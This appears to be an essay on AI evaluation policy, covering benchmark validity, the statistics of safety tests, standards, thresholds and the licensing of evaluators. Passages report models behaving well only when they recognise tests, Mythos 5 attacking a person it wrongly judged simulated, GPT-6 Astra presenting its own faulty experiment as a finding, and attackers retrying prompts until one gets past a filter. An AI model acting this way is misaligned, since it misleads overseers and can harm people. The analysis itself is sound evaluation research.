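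NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a voluntary program, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data NIST keeps secret. The first three tasks test how well models analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST (2026) promises to test every model with the same data, metrics and scoring.

Suppose a fire department wants a model to search drone photographs for people stranded by a flood, and a test of this kind shows that the model finds 94 out of every 100. Even if NIST ran the test perfectly, the fire chief still wouldn't know from the result whether to use the model. Missing six people in 100 is an improvement if tired crews miss 20, but not if they miss one. The chief also has to consider false alarms, since each one sends a boat away from somebody else.

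CAISI tests for more dangerous abilities, but the duties NIST lists for it don't include deciding how much risk is acceptable either.

### When a test supports a conclusion

Validity is the degree to which a test supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. A model's score on a chemistry exam may be good evidence of its knowledge of chemistry but poor evidence of whether a novice could use the model to make nerve gas.

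Brundage and colleagues want auditors to safeguard two kinds of validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An honesty test that a model can pass by refusing to answer has low construct validity. Ecological validity is the degree to which results carry over to real conditions. A medical advice test that uses only tidy textbook cases has less ecological validity, because real patients forget symptoms and mention irrelevant ones.

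A skilled evaluator can correctly apply a method that is itself invalid. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a method's credibility should rest on evidence of what it can detect, not only on how many people use it. They point to forensic science, where reviewers have checked the evidence behind methods already in use. In 2016, one such review, by the US president's science advisers, found that bite-mark matching fell far short of scientific validity. Dentists had by then used the method in American courts for decades to link suspects to bite marks. Other fields check their methods earlier. For example, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data.

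Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. A weak test with a clear warning still seems more useful than no test. If evaluators stayed silent whenever they lacked a reliable method, they could tell ministers little about whether a model hides its aims, which is one of the things ministers most want to know.

Leaked questions are one common threat to a benchmark's validity, because developers may end up training their models on them. Suppose a model could answer half the questions on a 100-question exam without having trained on any of them, but 30 were in its training data and it memorized the answers. It will get those 30 right and about half of the other 70, for a score of about 65, which overstates its ability by about 15 points.

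Keeping the questions secret, as NIST does, mostly solves this problem, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Epoch's review of eight benchmarks found that three were flawed, so mistakes are common enough to matter. An evaluator could let a second group inspect the questions in confidence, and could publish them once they are no longer in use. It also has to be careful about where it runs the test, because the developer may see questions sent to a model on its own servers.

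### Benchmark scores and real work

A benchmark with no leaks can still be a poor guide to how well a model will do real work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared these two and four other models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, with people grading the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

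An earlier round of the same project, in which the older models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, explains the grading. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, define a model's score as the share of an employee's grading criteria that its work meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. They give several reasons why benchmarks miss so much of this:

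- Benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade.
- They often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people.
- Developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, much as a school might teach to the SAT.

Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgment. In one case, Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluation body could publish a wrong result if it left such work to an AI agent and did not check it.

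A single index score can also hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index by subject for the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. A company that chose a programming model by overall score would have picked the one that scored lower in software engineering.

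*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested the same two models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was bad at software engineering. Epoch's tasks and GDPx are both built around real work, but they rank the models in opposite orders because they cover different work. Epoch's ranking therefore doesn't show that its tasks measure a model's real ability and the index doesn't. Kan and colleagues also deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, to focus on the areas where they expect AI to matter most. That is sensible for tracking progress, but buyers need a test that resembles their own work, and a city housing office would learn little from this one.

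Readers also need to know whether a percentage refers to parts of jobs or to whole jobs. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many freelance projects an AI agent completes well enough for a paying client to accept. The best model in its July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The leading models score much higher on Epoch's tasks, but a model that meets each of a job's 20 separate requirements 90% of the time will meet all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

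Both of these projects have a threshold as well as a test, because an employer or a client can decide what is good enough. This works when the person who sets the threshold also suffers from bad work, but not when a model might help someone make a weapon, because the victims would not be the customers who set the threshold.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for dangerous instructions 30 times and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 9.5% for 30 trials. A model that fails almost one time in ten would therefore still pass the whole test about 5% of the time.

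| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate left open (95% confidence) | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But no failures in 30 trials is weak evidence for a product with millions of users. One failure in 300 trials, instead of none, would raise the limit from about 1% to 1.6%, so a large test with one failure can be more reassuring than a small test with none.

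The calculation assumes independent trials. If the evaluator wrote 30 questions and asked each one ten times, the 300 answers may contain little more information than 30 would, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of different questions as well as the number of runs.

The trials also have to represent real use, and they may not if the model recognizes tests. Suppose it recognizes 80% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only 60 of 300 clean trials then provide evidence about its normal behavior, and the limit rises from about 1% to 4.9%. Making the trials more realistic would help more than adding trials of the same kind, which would help slowly. Recognizing tests doesn't always make a model look better. In UK AISI's replay of its July incident, Mythos 5 often concluded on weak evidence that the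 person it was attacking was simulated. A model that makes this mistake outside a test could do serious damage.

Setting a standard for misuse is harder still, because attackers search for a wording that works and then share it. Even an attacker with no special skill can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. The number of hours skilled testers needed to get past a filter may therefore be more informative than its failure rate.

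A test standard is hard to finish until somebody has set a maximum acceptable failure rate, because evaluators need one to decide how many trials to run. If one failure in 100 uses is tolerable, about 300 trials without a failure are enough, but showing that failures happen less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000. That many trials is feasible for an automated test but not for a study with human volunteers.

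### Who writes the rules

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the best-known American document. It groups an organization's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Measuring includes testing a system before it goes into use and regularly afterwards. The framework is voluntary and, by design, lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate.

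NIST has since become more specific about testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft, open for comment until October 6, that gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. This should produce tests that fit real use, but two hospitals that each build their own may be unable to compare results. NIST's testing platform gives every model the same tasks, which makes results easier to compare, but few buyers will find their own work among those tasks.

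The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. The company must adopt a policy, assess and treat its risks, audit itself and keep improving. An outside firm can certify that it does so. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a well-organized developer could hold a certificate while selling a dangerous model. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing whom an AI system might affect and how, but has no pass mark. Neither document sets rules for evaluators, who need separate standards.

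The EU wanted stricter standards than ISO/IEC 42001 for AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit, which the AI Act calls "high-risk". ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organization's own objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards by the end of April 2025, but their joint committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies approved emergency measures to speed up the work. In November the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, by up to 16 months. The delay in the standards matters because a company that follows an officially recognized European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires.

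For general-purpose models, the EU used a faster route. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with input from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

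Developers that sign the code must run rigorous tests that others could reproduce and whose results hold outside the test setting. They must also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. For each risk, developers define levels of capability, decide which are acceptable and explain why. They must leave a safety margin and can't proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

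Developers' own safety frameworks are the quickest to change. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks abilities that could lead to "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements, under some conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Developers still write these frameworks themselves, although California and New York already require them to publish one, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes.

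| Document | Time to write | Openness | Legal force | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk framework | About 18 months | Public comment, free to read | Voluntary | Each organization |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Usually about three years for an ISO standard | National standards bodies take part, and readers pay for a copy | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires them | Each organization |
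| European high-risk standards | Missed the 2025 deadline | National bodies and invited groups take part | Companies that follow a recognized standard are presumed to comply | The company, within the AI Act's limits |
| EU code of practice | About 10 months | Nearly 1,000 participants, free to read | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show they comply | The developer, which must justify its choice |
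| Developers' frameworks | Up to the company | The company writes alone and publishes the result | Some laws require companies to have one | The developer |

The EU code is probably the best compromise so far, since it took less than a year and is backed by a regulator. But in all of these documents, the organization that builds or uses the system still decides, at least at first, how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a developer's reasoning under the code, which is a real check but not the same as a limit that applies to every developer.

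### Measuring risk and deciding how much to accept

Many people think evaluators should measure risk while public authorities decide how much of it is acceptable. In Kalkar and colleagues' phrase, evaluators' findings are "evidence, not verdicts". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A test result can't settle whether to release a model, because the decision also depends on how much harm people should accept and for what benefit.
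2. How much harm to accept is a question of values, and skill in testing gives nobody special authority over it.
3. A dangerous model threatens many people who never chose to use it.
4. Those people can hold a public authority to account, through elections or the courts, in a way that they can't hold an evaluator or a developer to account.

Evaluators should therefore report what they find, and a public authority should set the threshold.

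The fire department's problem shows why the first premise is true, and the third is hard to deny for biological weapons or cyberattacks. The second is true but incomplete, because evaluators also make value judgments while measuring. If they required 99% confidence instead of 95%, the highest failure rate consistent with 30 trials without a failure would rise from 9.5% to about 14%. The right confidence level depends on how bad it would be to miss a danger. Kalkar and colleagues want such choices to be explicit. An authority could go further and set the confidence level along with the threshold.

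The fourth premise holds only if the threshold is public, because voters can't judge one they can't see. The NSA's standard for cyber capabilities is classified, so the premise doesn't hold for it.

Kalkar and colleagues go further and argue that those who set rules shouldn't apply them. The four premises don't require that separation, and the US car safety agency both sets and applies rules tolerably well. But the premises do rule out leaving the decision to a private evaluator or developer. Ohio's proposed licensing bill does worse than Connecticut's pilot in this respect. According to Kalkar and colleagues, evaluators in Connecticut would assess systems against risk standards set by the state, while Ohio would let each evaluator choose which risks to assess. An Ohio evaluator could therefore attract customers by choosing risks that those customers are likely to handle well.

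Public authorities have set very few thresholds for AI, so if evaluators don't say what their results mean, the developer will decide by default. Evaluators could instead report which of several possible thresholds a model would pass. For example, they might state that a model meets a limit of one failure in 100, but that the test was too small to show whether it meets a limit of one in 10,000. This would help a minister while leaving the choice of threshold to the minister.

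### The threshold in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill with a numerical threshold, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as killing 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage. News reports based on Politico's copy of the draft word the threshold differently. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that badly injured 60 people and killed none would count only under the second version. Politico's wording is probably more accurate, since its reporters had the draft.

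The danger must also come from a biological weapon, an AI going beyond human control or a cyberattack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model.

On paper this fits the argument fairly well, because Congress would set the limit and a judge would apply it. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) object that the proposal would let technology companies dictate acceptable death tolls. Having a developer draft the limit for its own products is uncomfortable, and the first number proposed often shapes the negotiation, but Congress could change it. Governments also routinely put a money value on lives. A billion dollars divided by 50 people is $20 million each, somewhat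 more than the roughly $13 million the US Transportation Department has used in recent years to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The threshold of 50 people is also far lower than the "thousands" in OpenAI's framework.

The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the numbers. Suppose a model with downloadable weights could help a small group make a virus, and the group would need a year to do it. The attack wouldn't be imminent on the day of release, but that would be the last day anyone could stop the model from spreading. Anthropic's own, broader policy framework from June 2026 would let the government block or deter models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". It also lists a fourth danger, the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, but the bill's threshold,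 as reported, is considerably narrower.

The reported wording also specifies a size of harm but no probability. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model raises an attacker's chance of making a deadly weapon from 1% to 3%. If 20 people a year try, the model adds an average of 0.4 successful attacks a year. If two people try, it adds 0.04, or one every 25 years. The evaluator can measure the change from 1% to 3%, and an intelligence agency can estimate how many people will try, but neither can determine whether the resulting rate of attacks is too high. Congress would have to set that limit, and the phrase "foreseeable, imminent risk" doesn't specify one.

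According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would require evaluators who find an imminent risk of a listed kind to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Evaluators would therefore have to decide what "imminent" means before any judge did. A duty to report specific results, such as a large increase in novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task, would be easier to follow and would leave the interpretation to officials.

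### Catastrophic and everyday harms

Thresholds of this kind reinforce Kalkar and colleagues' concern that evaluation neglects harms that are already common. Their survey of eight American laws and legislative proposals partly supports this concern. The three that provide for regular outside audits of AI developers (Illinois's law and two federal proposals) are all limited to catastrophic risks. The others mostly create registers, voluntary schemes or studies.

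Many serious harms would never reach such a threshold. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The accusations ruined some of them financially, but involved no cyberattack or biological weapon. Harms can also add up without any single disaster. If an AI tool that summarizes patients' notes caused one serious injury per million summaries, and hospitals made 100 million summaries a year, it would seriously injure 100 people a year. That is more than 50, but the injuries wouldn't result from any of the draft's three causes.

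Supporters of catastrophic thresholds can reasonably reply that a threshold for blocking a model needn't determine what evaluators test. Blocking a release is an extreme measure, so it makes sense to reserve it for extreme dangers. A hospital can switch off a faulty summarizing tool and compensate its patients, but nobody can recall a virus. Other laws and regulators also deal with everyday harms. Anthropic's framework, for example, would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states.

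This reply is convincing about the law but less so about money and attention. Companies pay for the tests that the law requires, so new evaluators will specialize in those. If the law requires audits only for weapons and loss of control, more firms will be able to do those audits, and few will be able to check an unemployment system. On the other hand, a virologist who stopped testing for biological weapons wouldn't become an expert on hiring bias, so cutting back on tests for catastrophic risks might not do much to improve tests for everyday ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much one kind of testing crowds out the other.

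Brundage and colleagues take a middle position. They want audits of frontier developers to also cover everyday failures, such as false medical information, and social harms, such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. This would broaden the audits without requiring new institutions, but they would still miss employers and agencies that misuse a sound model.

Everyday harms need their own thresholds, and governments have set some before. In 1978 American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring called the "four-fifths rule". If one racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, officials generally treat the gap as evidence of discrimination. If a screening tool picks 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 70%, which is below the limit. The rule is crude, and it can mislead when there are few applicants. But it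 gives private auditors a public limit to test against, and it is much easier to apply than a term like "imminent".

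## Accreditation and licensing of private evaluators

A private auditor can check a hiring tool against the four-fifths rule, but the employer paying for the audit usually can't tell whether it was done well. Someone has to decide what kinds of work each evaluator is qualified to do and when its approval expires. Approval to test hiring software for bias shouldn't last indefinitely or allow an evaluator to sell tests for biological weapons risks.

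### Registration, accreditation and licensing

Registration puts an evaluator on a public list. The evaluator supplies information about itself, which the office that keeps the list might not check. Accreditation adds a check of competence and impartiality. An evaluator can work without accreditation, but customers may prefer one that has it. Licensing makes it illegal to do the work without approval.

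Laws don't always use these words this way. California will require AI auditors to register before they can sell certain audits. Registration therefore has the legal force of a license, but nobody has to test an auditor's competence first. California will also "designate" independent verification organizations (IVOs), which amounts to accreditation by a state agency.

### The IVO model step by step

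Kalkar and colleagues have published the most detailed plan for how independent verification organizations (IVOs) could work. A hospital, for example, might need an outside check of an AI tool that summarizes patients' notes.

An evaluator first applies to an oversight body, which examines its expertise, security, conflicts of interest and methods. The body approves it only for a defined category of work, such as clinical software. If no single evaluator has all the skills needed, several can apply together, but one of them must be accountable for the result. The fund administrator then assigns an approved evaluator to the job and pays it from the pooled fund.

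Before testing, the evaluator writes a plan that specifies the version of the tool, its intended use, the patients it affects, the methods and the information needed. The oversight body decides whether the requests for information are reasonable. If the developer still refuses a reasonable request, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer can't get a clean report by withholding records.

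The final report links each conclusion to its evidence. The company can fix faults and have the evaluator retest the tool, or dispute a finding before a panel of other IVOs. The company and the oversight body receive the full report. The hospital receives the findings about its own use of the tool, with the developer's trade secrets removed, and the public gets a short statement of the result and its limits.

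The oversight body inspects some of the evaluator's completed work. It chooses some cases at random and others because the stakes were high or someone made a credible complaint. Inspectors can accept the work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. If a conclusion lacks support, the evaluator must redo the analysis at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures receives no new assignments and can lose its approval.

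This plan has sensible protections at every step, but it requires many institutions that don't exist yet. Each step would also need a short deadline, because otherwise a company could argue about access until the version under test was obsolete.

### What the states have passed

| Measure | Who approves evaluators | Is evaluation compulsory? | Risks covered | Dates | Legal benefit to a verified company |
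|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Any risk from an AI system or model | Signed September 2026, criteria due by January 1, 2028 | A court can consider the audit, but it doesn't decide the case |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a register | No, but auditors must register | Those in the state laws being audited | Signed September 2026, registration required from January 1, 2029 | None |
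| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | No | Set by the state | Passed May 2026 | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | Enacted July 2026, audits from January 1, 2028 | None in the official summary |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody, since it only orders a study | No | None yet | Enacted April 2026 | None |
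| Ohio HB 628 (pending) | Attorney general | No | Chosen by the evaluator | Introduced December 2025 | None that Kalkar and colleagues list |

The enacted text of California's IVO law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and changes to its funding. The agency must write procedures for ending a designation on grounds that include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Designations have no fixed expiry date, so an IVO keeps its status until someone acts to remove it.

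The companion law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), has stricter rules of conduct. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. They must keep their records for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

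AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. Under the final law, an auditor could submit a favorable report and immediately apply for a job at the company. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

A research institute will evaluate Connecticut's pilot program, report on it and make recommendations, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The program's limit of five IVOs makes them easier to supervise, but it leaves companies little choice if several turn out to be bad.

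Illinois requires much more of developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Illinois requires auditors to have shown expertise in frontier-model safety, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary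 of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Illinois thus requires audits but does not approve the auditors, while California will approve evaluators but will not require developers to hire them. A developer could cite a California designation as evidence that its Illinois auditor is competent. But California's agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria, and the Illinois audits start that day, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated anyone.

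### International standards for evaluators

Legislators can take some of the requirements for evaluators from existing standards. The industry group TechNet urged California to build on the work of established standards bodies, and three international standards are especially relevant.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the usual standard for accrediting laboratories, such as those that test drinking water. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, have competent staff, keep records that let someone repeat a test, and show that any method it invented is fit for its purpose. Accreditation normally covers only a list of specific tests. This would suit an AI evaluator that runs the same automated test on many models. It is harder to apply to a team that improvises ways around a model's safeguards, because the team's skill depends partly on not following a fixed procedure.

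ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organizations that run proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results. Organizers often convert each result to a *z*-score, (*x* − *X*)/*σ*, where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the expected spread. By convention, a laboratory fails if its score is 3 or higher, or −3 or lower. Suppose ten evaluators measure how many of 100 hacking tasks a model can complete. If the accepted value, based on their average, is 40 and the expected spread is 5, an evaluator that reports 58 gets a *z*-score of 3.6 and fails.

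However, that evaluator may have been the best at getting the model to perform. Planted flaws would help here too, because the organizer would know the right answer. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding proficiency tests among an evaluator's ordinary jobs where possible. Otherwise evaluators might take more care than usual during the test.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that audit and certify AI management systems of the kind described in ISO/IEC 42001. A body that meets the standard should be able to tell whether a developer has a risk policy and follows it. This is useful for audits like those in Illinois, which largely cover compliance and internal controls. Meeting the standard doesn't show that the body can determine whether a model would help someone make a virus.

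### What inspections of financial auditors find

An evaluator can meet every requirement when it applies and do careless work afterwards. The usual model for catching this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees financial auditors in the United States. An accounting firm has to register with the PCAOB before auditing a public company. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, read the auditor's working papers and question the team. They mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, without redoing the whole audit.

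The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence in about 34% of the audits it inspected in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. An auditor can reach the right conclusion on insufficient evidence, so these figures don't show how many companies published false accounts. They also overstate the problem in ordinary audits, because inspectors deliberately look for risky ones, and the rise through 2023 could partly reflect stricter inspections.

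Even so, inspectors find serious gaps in a large share of the financial audits they examine, although auditors have detailed standards, professional exams and decades of practice. AI evaluators have few of these advantages, so they are unlikely to do better. If evaluators were approved without inspections of their work, no one would know how often they fall short.

The PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm addresses them within a year. This gives firms a reason to fix the problems, but companies may hire an auditor without knowing about them. A year would be far too long for AI, because several generations of models could come out in that time.

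Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose tiers of certification and specialty endorsements, which would let a small firm qualify for cybersecurity work without expertise in every other area.

### The case for licensing

The argument for licensing private evaluators runs roughly as follows:

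1. Most people who rely on an evaluation can't judge its quality.
2. A careless evaluator can therefore charge less than a careful one and take its customers.
3. Many of the people a bad evaluation would hurt, such as a hospital's patients, didn't choose the evaluator.
4. A public authority can judge evaluators better than these people can, and can remove the bad ones.

A public authority should therefore approve evaluators before they can sell evaluations.

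The first two premises also support voluntary accreditation. If customers bore all the losses from a bad evaluation, they could decide for themselves whether accreditation was worth paying for. Only the third premise justifies making accreditation compulsory, because a developer may be happy with a careless evaluator while the public bears the risk.

But the argument supports a narrow license better than a broad one. Requiring a license for all AI testing would make it illegal for an unlicensed academic to publish a new way past a chatbot's filters, or at least let developers claim that it was. It makes more sense to license only evaluations that the law requires or that give the developer some legal benefit. California's register comes close to this, because it covers audits of compliance with state law and probably doesn't affect most safety research.

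Polls suggest that the idea is popular, but they have limits. Fathom, an organization that promotes IVOs, found in 2025 that 67% of Americans surveyed had a positive impression of the concept and 70% considered IVOs an important first step. Fathom had an interest in a favorable result, because it sponsored SB 813 and told legislators that it hoped to become one of the approved bodies. Quinnipiac University, which has no such interest, found in 2026 that 86% of Americans supported mandatory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if they slowed development, but that question didn't cover the licensing of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report both polls without their sample sizes.

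In a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI. They rated a mix of IVOs and other checks at least as favorably as IVOs alone for catching real harms. These findings fit a narrow license better than a broad one.

### Legal protection for verified companies

Companies need a reason to pay for voluntary evaluation, and some legislators have offered them protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813 began this way. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version under which a developer whose model had a certificate from an approved private body couldn't be held liable for injuries or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

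The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars and puts them on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the developer, because the AI application had a certificate.

Immunity also gives developers a reason to hire lenient evaluators. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit over a new model, for an expected loss of $10 million. A certification that grants full immunity is worth $10 million to the developer, however the evaluator reached its decision. If a strict evaluator has a 50% chance of certifying the model and a lenient one has a 90% chance, hiring the strict one is worth $5 million and the lenient one $9 million. The lenient evaluator could do less work and still charge up to $4 million more.

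After objections from consumer lawyers and civil society groups, the bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The presumption was much better than immunity, but most of the evidence needed to rebut it would have been in the developer's files. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later dropped the presumption too.

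Under the final law, an audit done to one of the standards the agency identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed reasonable safety standards, so the clause may not change much. It does create the right incentive, because a judge or jury can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. Connecticut's "evidentiary support" could work the same way if its courts consider the quality of the verification and not just whether the company has it.

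A federal draft bill would instead protect IVOs by making them immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Small evaluators need some protection, since a developer worth a trillion dollars could ruin one by suing over a damaging report. But this immunity would also cover an evaluator that carelessly approved a dangerous model. A better rule would protect honest negative findings from lawsuits by developers and leave evaluators liable to people hurt by a negligent approval.

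### Lenient evaluators and the cost of entry

Approved evaluators can still compete by being lenient. The Senate committee warned of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients. Licensing does little to prevent this unless the authority also inspects evaluators' work or takes the choice of evaluator away from developers, as the pooled fund would.

The 2025 version of SB 813 also allowed the attorney general to revoke a certifier's status if a model it had certified caused significant harm. That would give certifiers a strong reason to be careful, but it is a crude test of their work. If each certified model had a 1% chance of causing significant harm in a year, a body that certified 50 of them would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one causing such harm that year, even if it did everything right. Inspecting how a certifier reaches its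 decisions would be fairer and could be done before any harm occurs.

High entry costs are a problem because there are already few evaluators. In 2025 Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations could qualify under SB 813, and named itself as one of them. If licensing keeps out newcomers, the approved evaluators can raise their prices, and the state will find it hard to remove a bad evaluator without leaving developers with nobody to hire.

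The cost of joining California's register could depend on how many auditors sign up. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that, 50 auditors would each pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while 500 would each pay $10,000 to $20,000. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the program but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the state could subsidize small firms.

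Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the law's standards of independence and competence. Those rules are strict about conflicts of interest, but accountants wrote them mainly for financial work. Large accounting firms could therefore enter the market quickly, while a small laboratory with better technical skills would have to build its compliance procedures from scratch.

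### Licensing before the methods are ready

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can properly license AI evaluators while they have so few validated methods. An authority can test whether a water laboratory measures lead correctly, but it has no equally reliable way to test whether an evaluator can detect hidden objectives in a model.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups made a similar argument against AB 1405. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and objected that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources. In its analysis, the committee concluded nearly the opposite, that California had failed to require independent audits because it had no framework for deciding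 who could do them. The committee was right about auditors' conduct, because a state can forbid conflicts of interest before the science improves. The industry groups had a better point about methods. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards exist for much of frontier AI safety.

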